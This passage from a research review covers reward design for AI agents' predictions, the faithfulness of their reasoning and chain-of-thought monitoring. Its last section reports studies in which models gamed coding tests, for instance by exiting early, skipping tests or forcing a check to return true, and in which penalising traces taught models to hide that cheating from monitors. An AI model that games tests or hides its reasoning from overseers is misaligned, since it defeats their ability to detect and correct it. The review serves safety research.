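Tan and colleagues work out which rewards avoid the problem. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer stated with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. The reward is safe from deliberate failure if these conditions hold:

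- f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c for every c between 0 and 1, and this shared value is never positive
- as c approaches 0, f(c) is at least as large as g(c)

The condition on the slopes that makes honest confidence optimal also means that f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases. An honest model's expected reward is c × f(c) + (1 − c) × g(c), and the slope of this reward is f(c) − g(c). This difference never shrinks as confidence increases, so if it is not negative near zero confidence, it is not negative at any higher confidence. An honest model then never loses reward by improving its chance of being right.

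For the Brier score, f(0) is 1 − k and g(0) is 0, so k can be at most 1. Damani and colleagues showed that their guarantee needs a bounded score, and this result adds a limit on the score's weight. The log score fails at any weight because a right answer with almost no confidence gets an unlimited penalty. A trainer can still use it by setting a minimum confidence and keeping the weight small. With a minimum of about 0.5%, the largest safe weight is 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. The table shows that this version kept its accuracy. A lower minimum requires a smaller weight, so the limit would be about 0.14 with the 0.1% minimum that Ye and colleagues used, although their agent could not make a Polymarket event fail.

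Safe rewards can still favour overconfidence or underconfidence. Suppose the true chance of success is 70%. With the Brier score at k = 1, stating 90% or 50% lowers the expected reward by the same amount, 0.04. Another safe reward gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated chance of success. Here, stating 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.13 and stating 50% lowers it by only 0.05, so a model that is unsure of its chances does better by erring on the low side. Tan and colleagues also built rewards that favour overconfidence. The trained models' overconfidence mostly followed the expected order and was highest after training on correctness alone.

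A reward that strongly punishes overconfidence can slow learning even if it gives the model no incentive to fail. With the c + ln(1 − c) reward, accuracy on easy DeepMath questions was 33%, compared with 53% when the reward was for correctness alone. Tan and colleagues suggest that early in training this reward favours answers with low stated confidence. These are less often right, so the model gets fewer correct answers to learn from.

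Low confidence can also result from a mistake. In a few runs, the model chose a confidence of 10 out of 100 while writing that its answer came directly from one of the documents. It had probably read the scale as 0 to 10. When Tan and colleagues repeated these runs, most of the results were normal. Still, a trainer who looked only at the numbers could have mistaken the error for caution.

### Making a forecast come true

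A model that predicts its patch will fail can make the prediction come true by writing a broken patch. The usual theory of scoring rules excludes such cases by assuming that the forecaster can't influence the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956 and that most later work has kept it.

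*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies performative predictions, which are forecasts that change the outcome just by being made public. Suppose a project's maintainers read a coding agent's forecast that they will merge its patch, and a confident forecast impresses them, so the real chance of a merge is 30% plus half the chance the agent states. If the agent states 60%, the real chance is also 60%, so the forecast is honest, and the expected Brier score is 0.24. If it states 100%, the real chance rises to 80% and the expected score improves to 0.20 (lower is better), so the agent does better by overstating its confidence.

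Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such conflicts are normal. Under fairly mild assumptions, a forecast between 0% and 100% is almost never both honest and the one that scores best. In simulations, forecasts were often off by more than 5 to 10 percentage points.

The score can also favour one honest forecast over another. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once readers acted on them. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.24 for 60% and 0.09 for the other two, so the AI should prefer 10% or 90%. The score gives it no reason to choose 10%, which would save the bank, over 90%.

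A better scoring rule helps only in limited cases. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that make the highest-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honest, but these rules make accuracy matter exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no rule can do this. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models yes-or-no forecasts with audits and finds a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate.

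Changing the training procedure is more promising. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest holding the outcome's probability fixed while improving the forecast, then updating the probability and repeating. If the agent in the merge example starts by forecasting 100%, the real chance is 80%, so its next forecast is 80%. The real chance then becomes 70%, then 65%, and the forecasts approach the honest 60%. RWML has the same protection because its predictions can't change the recorded outcomes. The researchers did not test whether this prevents gaming, but the design implies that it does.

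### Choosing predictable results

An agent that acts can influence the outcome without anyone reading its forecast, simply by choosing an action with a predictable result.

RLCR's guarantee for k = 1 covers only predictions of success. Suppose a customer-service agent also has to predict whether the customer's next message will be a question, and a second Brier penalty of the same weight applies to that prediction. Offering a refund resolves 60% of complaints, and half of customers reply with a question. Sending a standard form resolves 40%, and customers always reply by returning the form.

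| Action | Chance of success | Reward for success and its forecast | Penalty for predicting the reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a refund | 60% | 0.36 | −0.25 | 0.11 |
| Send the form | 40% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Close the chat | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent forecasts honestly in every row, but it still earns the most by sending the form. If the refund worked only 45% of the time, its total would be −0.05, and even closing the chat would be better.

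With a weight below 0.8 on the second penalty, the refund would again score highest. But no fixed weight is safe for every case, because the difference between two actions in their chances of success can be arbitrarily small. The penalties also add up. Thirty yes-or-no predictions in one run can have a total expected penalty of up to 7.5, far more than the reward of 1 for success. Averaging the penalties instead of adding them would limit their total effect, and a low weight would then confine the harm to choices between actions with similar chances of success.

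There is little direct evidence that language agents choose actions with easily predicted outcomes to earn prediction rewards. VAGEN's agents had little reason to do so because the task reward was much larger than the prediction reward, and ANTE's results do not settle the question.

### Keeping the prediction reward away from actions

A trainer can remove much of this incentive by giving the action no credit for the prediction, as one version of ANTE does. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested this for confidence in answers. In its method, DCPO, the model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, and then its confidence. GRPO calculates one advantage for correctness, which applies only to the reasoning and answer, and another for confidence, which applies only to the confidence tokens. Training therefore doesn't reinforce a deliberately wrong answer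 for being easy to predict.

They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and averaged the results over five tests:

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, with stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

Separating the rewards raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points and halved the calibration error. On three programming tests, DCPO averaged 51.5% accuracy, compared with 51.4% for correctness training and 48.2% for RLCR.

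RLCR doesn't reward deliberate failure, so something else must explain its lower accuracy. Ma and colleagues prove that if an overconfident model tends to be more confident when it is right, the updates that raise its accuracy partly conflict with those that improve its calibration. The two kinds of update interfere with each other when a single reward covers the whole response.

DCPO's confidence reward can favor overconfidence. The reward is minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target that mixes the group's success rate with the result of the individual attempt. Suppose 70% of attempts succeed, the two parts have equal weight, and the model can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones. The target is 85% after a success and 35% after a failure, and the model does best by always stating 85%. If the difference were squared, the model would do best here by stating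 the average target, 70%. Tan and colleagues also point out that DCPO's reward is not a proper score.

For an agent, it also matters whether the prediction comes before or after the action. DCPO's model states its confidence after the answer, when the stated confidence can no longer change the result. VAGEN's agent writes its prediction before the action and can read it when choosing the action. Even if the prediction reward applied only to the words of the prediction, training could still favour predictions that lead the agent to make them true. An agent that has just written "every test will fail" may be more likely to write code that fails. *Role-Agent* avoids this within a single step by asking for the prediction after the agent has chosen its action.

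A forecast about the end of a long run is harder to isolate, because the agent takes many more actions after making it. The trainer could remove the forecast from the text the agent sees in later steps, or ask another copy of the model for it. Ge and colleagues did not test whether ANTE's forecasts influenced the commands that followed.

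## Whether graded steps are the ones that drive the action

Suppose the coding agent writes "the last test will fail" and then runs the tests. The last test fails, so the agent earns its prediction reward. But it may run the tests after every edit, regardless of what it expects. In that case, the prediction is accurate but doesn't affect what the agent does.

Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what determines the model's action. No one can observe this directly, so researchers change the text and measure how the action changes. For a stated prediction, a simple measure is

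effect of a prediction = chance of the action after the original prediction − chance of the same action after a changed one

Suppose the agent opens the last test's file 90% of the time after writing "the last test will fail". If it opens the file only 20% of the time after an experimenter changes the sentence to "all tests will pass", the effect is 0.7. If it still opens the file 88% of the time, the effect is 0.02, and the agent would have acted almost the same way without the prediction. The matcher's score is the same in both cases.

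### Editing the reasoning

*Project Ariadne* (2026) gives a formal version of this test. The experimenter replaces one reasoning step with a step that contradicts it, has the model rewrite all the later steps, and compares the new final answer with the original. The model rewrites the later steps because a prediction can affect the action through them, and the original versions would still contain the old plan.

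An experiment in *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) shows that an agent's reasoning can determine its action even when the reasoning contradicts the history. The agent had to move log files, some of which were locked. The researchers wrote pairs of histories that differed only in whether a file was locked, then gave the agent the reasoning written for the other history in the pair. The agent followed the supplied reasoning, and when that reasoning stayed the same, changing the history changed whether the agent moved the file in at most two of more than 100 pairs. In a harder version, where the lock changed during the task, one model moved a locked file in 39 pairs because the supplied reasoning treated it as unlocked.

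But when the researchers edited only the sentences about the lock, the agent's move changed in just one pair. The action seems to depend on the trace's conclusions and plan rather than on its individual statements of fact. A stated prediction is more like a sentence about the lock than a plan, so editing a prediction might also have little effect unless the model can revise what comes after it.

Edits can also change the action for reasons unrelated to their content. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), adding a neutral sentence to the reasoning changed the agent's preferred action in 9.6% of cases. Editing a prediction would have to change the action clearly more often than that for the prediction to count as a cause. In the same experiments, reasoning text lost influence as the agent came to prefer one action more strongly, so the effect of an edit also depends on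 where in the trace the prediction appears.

Cutting text out is even less reliable. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that decide whether to intervene or stay silent. Cutting their reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. The models were evidently reacting to the unusual format as well as to the lost content. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions closer to the originals than filler did, so the content had a modest influence.

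A good test therefore needs edits that should not change the action. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) includes such edits in its protocol, under which the action should change when a decisive fact changes and stay the same when only irrelevant details change. For the coding agent, an experimenter could change the predicted test result in one copy of the trace and the predicted running time in another.

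A strong effect is not always desirable, either. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes a model trained to choose the better of two household actions. When the researchers inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action, the original model followed it 82% of the time and the trained model 28%. The trained model still used its own reasoning to some extent, since its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 80.75% when it had to choose without reasoning. It would look less faithful than the original model on an editing test, but part of the difference is that it had learned to reject bad arguments.

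### Acting without the reasoning

Another test is to make the agent act immediately and compare its actions with the ones it takes after reasoning. In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this test throughout training. Their agents worked in ALFWorld, in simulated science experiments and on a benchmark of tool calls. To skip the reasoning, the researchers began the agent's response with the marker that opens an action.

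Training improved the actions the agent chose both with and without reasoning. Reasoning still helped, but its advantage did not grow. This was also true on unfamiliar household tasks, whether Liu and colleagues measured task success or had GPT-5.4 judge which of two actions was better. Training had mostly made the agent better at choosing the action directly from the prompt.

An agent might rely on its written reasoning even if it would choose the same action without it. To check this, Liu and colleagues replaced the agent's trace with one that led to a different action. Later versions of the agent were more likely than earlier ones to keep their original action. This seems to conflict with the log-file experiment, where the agent nearly always followed the supplied reasoning. An agent has good reason to ignore reasoning about another task, which may partly explain the difference. Liu and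 colleagues used randomly chosen traces and often cut them short, while the log-file traces fitted the situation except for one fact.

Liu and colleagues attribute the trend to the length of an agent's prompt, which contains the instructions and the history so far. When the model chose an action, nearly 80% of its attention went to the prompt, so training on the action mostly strengthens the direct route from prompt to action. On mathematics and science questions with short prompts, actions with and without reasoning did not become more alike during training.

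They also tested a remedy: in 30% of the training examples, they trained the model only on its reasoning, not on the words of the action. With GRPO, this raised success on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks from 44% to 52% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 86% to 89% for an 8-billion-parameter one. In separate supervised runs, the advantage of reasoning first over acting immediately generally grew in two of the three environments and changed inconsistently in the third.

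More accurate predictions don't prove that an agent uses them to choose its actions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that 78.3% of the explicit predictions in an agent's thinking text on Terminal-Bench 2.0 were right after training on next-state prediction, compared with 69.9% before. It also describes a case in which the agent appears to simulate a command and then revise its plan. The prediction may have led to the revision, or the agent may have already settled on the new plan when it wrote this text. Only editing the prediction and seeing whether the action changes could distinguish the two.

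Agents can even improve at a task while getting worse at prediction. Xu and colleagues repeated the RWML training on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks. Task training alone raised success from 17.7% to 78.3%, but it made the model worse than the untrained one at predicting the next state without reasoning. Agents that learned prediction first reached 84.4% and kept most of their improvement in prediction. This extra success doesn't show that the agent consults a prediction before it acts.

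### Whether a reader can reach the answer

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, combine a test of what the model uses with a test of what an outsider can follow. Their first measure, causal importance, cuts the trace after each token and makes the model answer at once. At each cut, they compare the probability of the model's final answer with its probability after the full trace, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between probability distributions. Causal importance is the average of these distances:

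causal importance = average over all cuts of JS(probability after the cut, probability after the full trace)

Suppose the model gives its final answer a probability of 90% after the full trace. If it already gave that probability before writing anything, every distance is 0. If the probability stays at 20% until halfway through and then jumps to 90%, the distance is about 0.28 for the first half (with natural logarithms) and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.14. Delaying the jump until the end would raise the average to nearly 0.28. The measure therefore depends partly on how late the model reaches its conclusion. It can also exaggerate the importance of the content because it relies on cutting text, as the filler experiment showed.

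The second measure, sufficiency, removes the answer from the trace and gives the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, which answers once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. A low score means the trace is too vague to lead to an answer by itself, but a high score doesn't show that every step is present or that the original model used them.

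Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks, rewarding only the final answer. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In geometry, the traces began to include calculations, such as slopes and intersections. In a task about rotating and cropping grids of numbers, accuracy improved while the traces shrank to restatements of the instructions.

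The researchers then trained the model to answer the same tasks without reasoning. On tasks where the reasoning had scored low on both measures, the models trained without it did about 5 percentage points better on average. Where at least one score was high, the models that reasoned did 18 points better. This is good evidence that the model did not need its reasoning to learn the tasks where both scores were low.

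Two repairs worked. On eight tasks where both scores had been close to zero, Yu and colleagues trained the model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, without showing it the answers, before training it with the usual reward. With 64 examples per task, causal importance reached about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the examples, and sufficiency reached about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Accuracy also improved.

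The other repair adds one of the two scores to the reward. Rewarding either score generally raised both and left accuracy about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into the trace, so the researchers also measured sufficiency after removing paraphrases of the question from the trace, and the score still improved. They don't report a similar check for causal importance, which a model could raise by stating its conclusion only at the end.

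### When the graded answer is itself a forecast

In the puzzle tasks, the model works out an answer that already exists, whereas Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) rewarded forecasts in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. Qwen3-8B read two research ideas and predicted which had done better on a given benchmark. A right prediction earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3, with up to one more point for using the required format. The model had to choose the same idea whichever order the pair came in, so random guessing would be right only 25% of the time.

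| Training | Reasoning by the end | Main test | Test set from other researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, prediction only | None | 77.1% | 63.4% |
| Reward only | Disappeared | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| 170 worked examples, then reward | Coherent | 71.4% | 61.8% |
| Same examples, different version of GRPO | Superficial | 71.4% | 67.5% |

In the run with only the reward, the model stopped reasoning partway through training but kept writing the markers that earned format points. Mule and colleagues then added a penalty for responses under 600 characters, and the model filled the space by repeating three or four sentences. Starting with worked examples prevented this in one run. In the other, the model gradually shortened its reasoning and often gave weak arguments, such as claiming that one idea was more recent when neither description gave a date.

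The model with coherent reasoning did worst on the outside test set, and the model with superficial reasoning did best. These are single runs and the differences may be partly noise, but they provide no evidence that coherent reasoning was producing the right forecasts. A reward for accurate forecasts can therefore improve the forecasts while the reasoning that precedes them becomes useless. In this experiment, though, the forecast was the final answer, and no action depended on it.

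### Where step labels come from

If a reward for the final result doesn't train the steps well, a trainer can reward the steps themselves, which is called process supervision. The source of the labels then determines which kinds of steps earn reward.

In early work, Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) had human raters judge the steps of mathematical solutions. Lightman and colleagues collected their labels in the PRM800K dataset and used a reward model trained on it to pick the best of many sampled solutions. The raters stopped at the first error, so the labels contain little information about how a model recovers from a mistake.

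Labels can also come from final results. In the simplest version, the trainer lets the model finish the task several times from the same step and counts the successes. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step scores 0.75. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, avoid the extra continuations by training a model to estimate two probabilities for each step: that it breaks reasoning that was valid so far, and that it repairs reasoning that contained an error. The chance that the reasoning is valid after a step is then

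valid now = valid before × (1 − break) + invalid before × repair

If the reasoning so far has a 70% chance of being valid, and the next step has a 10% chance of breaking valid reasoning and a 50% chance of repairing invalid reasoning, the new probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. The probability after the last step should match whether the solution was right. Since it depends on the estimates for every earlier step, its error also trains those estimates.

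The method still needs some human labels. Gan and colleagues combined a fifth of PRM800K with a larger set of solutions labelled only as right or wrong. On a test of finding errors in individual steps, the combination scored 65.8, against 58.3 for the human labels alone and 56.2 for final results alone. They then used the step scores in reinforcement learning whenever all of the model's attempts at a problem had failed, since GRPO provides no training signal in that case. This raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests to 65.4%, from 63.0% with ordinary GRPO. Poor step labels can be worse than none, since using a step scorer trained on the human labels alone lowered average accuracy to 59.0%.

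A program can sometimes check each step instead. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, used programs that can solve the task to grade every move an agent made. In Sokoban, the program searches for the shortest solutions. In Sudoku, it knows the solution and which cells the agent can fill next. In Minesweeper, it calculates each cell's chance of holding a mine from what the agent can see. A move earns 1 if it is among the program's preferred moves, 0 if it is legal but not preferred, and −1 if it is invalid. (In Sudoku, a wrong entry also earns −1.)

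At each position, the agent proposes four responses, and training compares their rewards. The agent then plays one of the best-scoring moves, which also steers it towards promising positions. The table shows the percentage of games Qwen3-4B solved.

| Training | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Final result only (GRPO) | 12.2 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| Step values estimated from continuations | 6.8 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
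| Moves graded by a solver | 28.4 | 80.6 | 32.6 |

The gains are large, although the methods used different amounts of computation. Much of the benefit comes from the solver's grades, since the agent still solved 22.6% in Sokoban when Yuan and colleagues used them without the groups of four. The grades also need to be reliable, because success fell to 14.6%, close to GRPO's result, when the researchers randomly swapped the grades of 20% of the legal moves.

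Most agent tasks have no solver, so Yuan and colleagues also tried a stronger language model as the reference for customer service tasks in τ²-Bench. Success rose to 46.4% on new airline tasks, compared with 34.8% for GRPO, and to 55.3% on new retail tasks, compared with 43.4%. On phone-company tasks, which were not part of training, the agent's average success was only slightly higher than the untrained model's (22.5% against 20.2%), and it succeeded on all three attempts at fewer tasks than the untrained model did.

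This reward depends only on the move. The graded step is the action itself, so it always affects what happens next. But training still reinforces whatever reasoning came before a good move, so the reasoning can end up as empty as it can under a reward for the final result. Yuan and colleagues show one Minesweeper response in which the trained agent combines clues to find a safe cell, but they don't test whether such reasoning drives the moves.

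The sources differ in how they would treat an accurate prediction that has no effect on the action. This comparison is an inference from how the labels work:

| Source of the label | What earns a high score | Credit for an accurate prediction with no effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Human rater | A correct step | Probably |
| Change in the success rate of continuations | A step that makes success more likely | No |
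| Solver | A good action | None for the prediction itself |
| Outcome observed later | A prediction that comes true | Yes |

Only the change in success rate depends on whether a sentence affects what follows. The weak results in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, which used only three continuations per estimate, suggest that this measure is also noisy and takes a lot of compute.

### Rewarding reasoning that supports the answer

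A less demanding way to reward useful text is to measure how much it helps the model reach a known right answer. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (Sun, Kao and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a visual task in a method called RITA. The model reads a request, such as a need to hold soapy water, reasons about it, and draws a box around a suitable object in a photograph. When rewarded only for the box, the model sometimes drew the right box after reasoning about the wrong object. In one case it located a tray but called it a bucket.

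Sun and colleagues found that training on the box alone made this mismatch more common. Among the boxes that were right only after training, 15.8% came with the wrong object label, compared with 6.5% of the boxes that were right before training. The labels came from the model's answers, not its thinking text, so the figures measure the mismatch only indirectly.

To calculate its thinking reward, RITA keeps the model's reasoning trace, replaces the model's answer with the correct one, and averages the probabilities the model gives to the correct answer's tokens. The photograph alone may make that answer likely, but GRPO compares attempts at the same example, so a trace gains an advantage only by making the correct answer more likely than the other traces do.

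A second reward connects the trace with the box the model actually drew:

consistency reward = (overlap with the correct box − 0.1) × thinking reward

With a thinking reward of 0.9, a box with an overlap of 0.8 earns 0.63, and one that misses completely loses 0.09. Because this penalty is small and the thinking reward is also added separately, good reasoning followed by a complete miss still earns 0.81 in total.

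When trained with both the box reward and the consistency reward, the model named the right object for 86.6% of ordinary requests and 75.0% of unusual ones, compared with 83.7% and 71.5% with the box reward alone. The consistency reward by itself did slightly worse than no extra reward. When Sun and colleagues scored the model's own answer instead of the correct one, naming accuracy fell slightly, probably because the reward then also favoured traces that led confidently to a wrong answer.

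### What this implies for graded predictions

None of these studies edited a rewarded prediction and then measured the effect on the action, so the implications for prediction rewards are inferences.

A prediction reward alone gives the agent no reason to use its predictions. The coding agent gets the same reward for predicting "the last test will fail" whether it then fixes the cause or ignores the warning. The task reward does favour using a prediction, but only when the prediction improves the action. If Liu and colleagues' results extend to these agents, predictions will improve actions less often as training teaches the agent to choose well directly from the prompt. Higher task success after training on predictions would not show that the agent uses them, because the training can change how the agent chooses even if it ignores what it predicted.

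The position of the prediction probably also affects whether it drives the action. VAGEN's agent writes its plan before its prediction, and the log-file experiment suggests that the agent would follow the plan even if the prediction were edited. In *Role-Agent*, the agent predicts after choosing its action, so the graded text cannot have driven that choice.

Predictions have more influence when the agent needs them to choose between actions. Wu and colleagues' web agent compared results predicted by a separate model, so changing a prediction could directly change the agent's choice. However, the environment shows only the result of the action the agent takes. If the same model chose the action and wrote all the predictions, and was rewarded for accuracy, it could justify its choice by predicting bad results for the other actions, and those predictions would not be tested. In a simulator,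 a trainer could prevent this by sometimes running a rejected action in a copy of the environment and grading the prediction for it too.

A trainer could also adapt RITA's idea and reward a prediction for making a good action more likely. If a solver identifies the best move, and the agent has a 60% chance of choosing it without the prediction and 80% with it, the reward is 0.2. Giving the reward only when the prediction comes true would keep the agent from being rewarded for a false but useful claim. No one appears to have tried this.

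The missing experiment, which is simpler than any of these rewards, is to take an agent trained with a prediction reward, change the predicted result in its trace, and let it continue from there. An irrelevant edit of the same length would be the control. Repeating the experiment at several points in training, and on an agent trained without the prediction reward, would show whether grading predictions makes the agent rely on them more or less.

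## What rewarding or penalising reasoning text does to monitoring

Developers also read reasoning traces to catch misbehavior. Usually one AI agent, the monitor, reviews another agent's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists such a monitor as one layer of a larger system, which also includes probes on the model's internal activity and a human response.

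No one appears to have measured how a prediction reward affects this kind of monitoring. The evidence comes from other training signals, mainly penalties for reasoning traces that mention misbehaviour and task rewards that favour the wrong behaviour.

### Catching an agent that cheats

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, had GPT-4o monitor a more capable OpenAI model while it trained on coding tasks. The model had to add features to a program so that all the tests passed. It found that it could get the reward without doing the work, either by ending the program before all the tests had run or by making the code skip tests. A simple text search could find both tricks afterwards, so the researchers could count how many cases the monitor had caught.

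| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and final output | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| The same, plus the reasoning trace | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The traces helped the monitor because the model often wrote down its plan before carrying it out. In one case it wrote that a real solution would be hard and that it could make a checking function always return true. Reading the traces added few false alarms. The text search counted 77% of the flags as right for the monitor with traces and 81% for the monitor without them, but some of the flags it counted as wrong were for other kinds of cheating.

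### Measuring monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) introduces a broader test. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether the agent is cheating. This depends on both the agent and the monitor, since a trace in French is useless to a monitor that reads only English. A trace can leave out much of what determined an action, and so be unfaithful, but still contain enough for a monitor to predict the property.

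According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments. There are three types:

- In an intervention evaluation, the researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint that the answer is D, and check whether the model's answers change. The monitor has to find evidence that the hint influenced the answer.
- In a process evaluation, the model solves a problem that has only a few known solutions. For a physics question about the speed of a muon, experts listed three valid routes. If the model gets the answer right, the monitor should be able to find one of those routes in the trace.
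- In an outcome-property evaluation, the result reveals what the model did. If a coding task is impossible and the tests still pass, the model must have subverted them, and the monitor has to find signs of this.

The score is

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cheating runs the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of honest runs it does not flag. The product of the two rates is 0.25 for a monitor that flags half of all runs at random, and 0 for one that flags every run.

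Guan and colleagues chose g-mean² over F1 because F1 depends on how often the model cheats. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of cheating runs and 10% of honest ones. If the model cheats in half its runs, F1 is 0.90. If it cheats in 1% of them, most flags are false alarms and F1 falls to 0.15, even though the traces are just as informative. The g-mean² is 0.81 in both cases.

Intervention evaluations need an adjustment. If a model answers D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it, some of the D answers given with the hint would have occurred anyway, and no one can tell which. At least 60 of the 85 percentage points must come from the hint, so a monitor that flags 60/85, or 71%, of those answers gets an adjusted true positive rate of 1. If it flags only 60% of them, its adjusted rate is 0.60/0.71, or 0.85. The formula multiplies this rate by the geometric mean of the true negative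 rates with and without the hint. The estimate becomes unreliable when the hint has almost no effect, and *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) adds a filter for such cases.

Across the suite, monitors that read only the trace did much better than those that read only actions and answers. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. But all the monitors were OpenAI models, so traces from other OpenAI models may have been easier for them to interpret.

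### Penalizing a trace for mentioning cheating

A trainer could also use the monitor to discourage cheating. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced model that had to repair code until all the tests passed. They instructed it not to edit the tests but did not prevent it from doing so. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed any of the original ones. The monitor, again GPT-4o, read only the trace.

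When the reward depended only on the tests, the model cheated more and more but wrote about it openly in its reasoning. Halfway through training, the monitor caught almost every case. A second model got the reward only if the tests passed and the monitor didn't flag its reasoning. It solved more problems honestly than the first model and cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell to almost zero.

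An invented group of four attempts shows why this can happen under GRPO:

| Attempt | Advantage, tests only | Advantage, tests and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, tests pass | +0.58 | +1 |
| Honest, tests fail | −1.73 | −1 |
| Cheats, trace mentions it | +0.58 | −1 |
| Cheats, trace doesn't mention it | +0.58 | +1 |

The penalty discourages cheating that the model mentions in its trace, but training reinforces unmentioned cheating as strongly as honest success. If unmentioned cheating is rare at first, the penalty mostly favours honest work, which may be why it helped early in training.

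To locate the change, Baker and colleagues had each model retry until the monitor accepted a solution, up to 32 times. Early in training, the penalized model produced more honest solutions and no more cheats than the unpenalized model. About a quarter of the way through, the share of its accepted solutions that were cheats began to rise quickly. This share stayed low for the unpenalized model, although later in training the monitor often rejected all 32 of its attempts.

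The researchers could see the change only because they had an independent test for cheating. In most real training, a developer would see the monitor's flags disappear but couldn't tell whether the cheating had stopped. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest not putting strong training pressure on reasoning traces, even if this makes the model slightly less capable or more expensive to run. The Frontier Model Forum is more open to rewarding reasoning steps, because future research may show that this improves safety enough to justify some loss of monitorability.

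### How far concealment spreads

In 2026, researchers tested whether concealment learned on some tasks carries over to others. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions with leaked information in the prompt, such as a grader's scores or the user's opinion. The models were instructed to ignore this information, but the reward favoured answers that used it. A language model penalised reasoning text that revealed this use. The researchers trained on three of four question sets and tested on the fourth and on medical questions in which the user holds a dangerous false belief.

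On the training questions, the models exploited the leaks almost every time, and the monitor flagged almost none of the traces. In the clearest runs, the same pattern appeared on the unfamiliar questions, including the medical ones. It also appeared when the penalty applied only to the summary that the user sees. Baker and colleagues had warned that penalising the summary could affect the trace in this way, because the same weights produce both.

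The effect varied. When the researchers worked the leaked information into ordinary prose, Qwen3-8B's concealment carried over to two of the four held-out question sets. The models could exploit the leaks without written reasoning, so these results may not extend to harder forms of cheating.

Guan and colleagues found much less spread in a more realistic setting. They trained a model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on a broad mix of tasks and penalised traces that mentioned three topics, including reward hacking (getting a high reward without doing the intended task). Monitorability did not fall overall, though it fell slightly in one of the 13 evaluations, which used impossible coding tasks.

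The strength of the pressure could explain the difference. Guan and colleagues suspect that the three topics rarely came up in their training data, so the penalty rarely applied. Most of the Qwen models' training examples, by contrast, included an incentive to conceal something.

In another run, Guan and colleagues penalized any trace that made the model's later actions easy to predict, and monitorability dropped sharply across the suite. Most of the drop came from the traces becoming much shorter, but monitorability kept falling after their length stabilized.

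### Grading traces by accident

Developers sometimes accidentally put training pressure on reasoning traces. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined a case at OpenAI in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Some of the language models that scored attempts during training could see the traces as well as the answers. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. Anthropic made a similar mistake in 8% of training episodes for three Claude models.

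OpenAI found no clear difference between graders' scores with and without the traces. Monitorability also stayed about the same during the affected stages of training. This removed about 80% of the extra concern that the mistake had raised for Redwood's reviewer.

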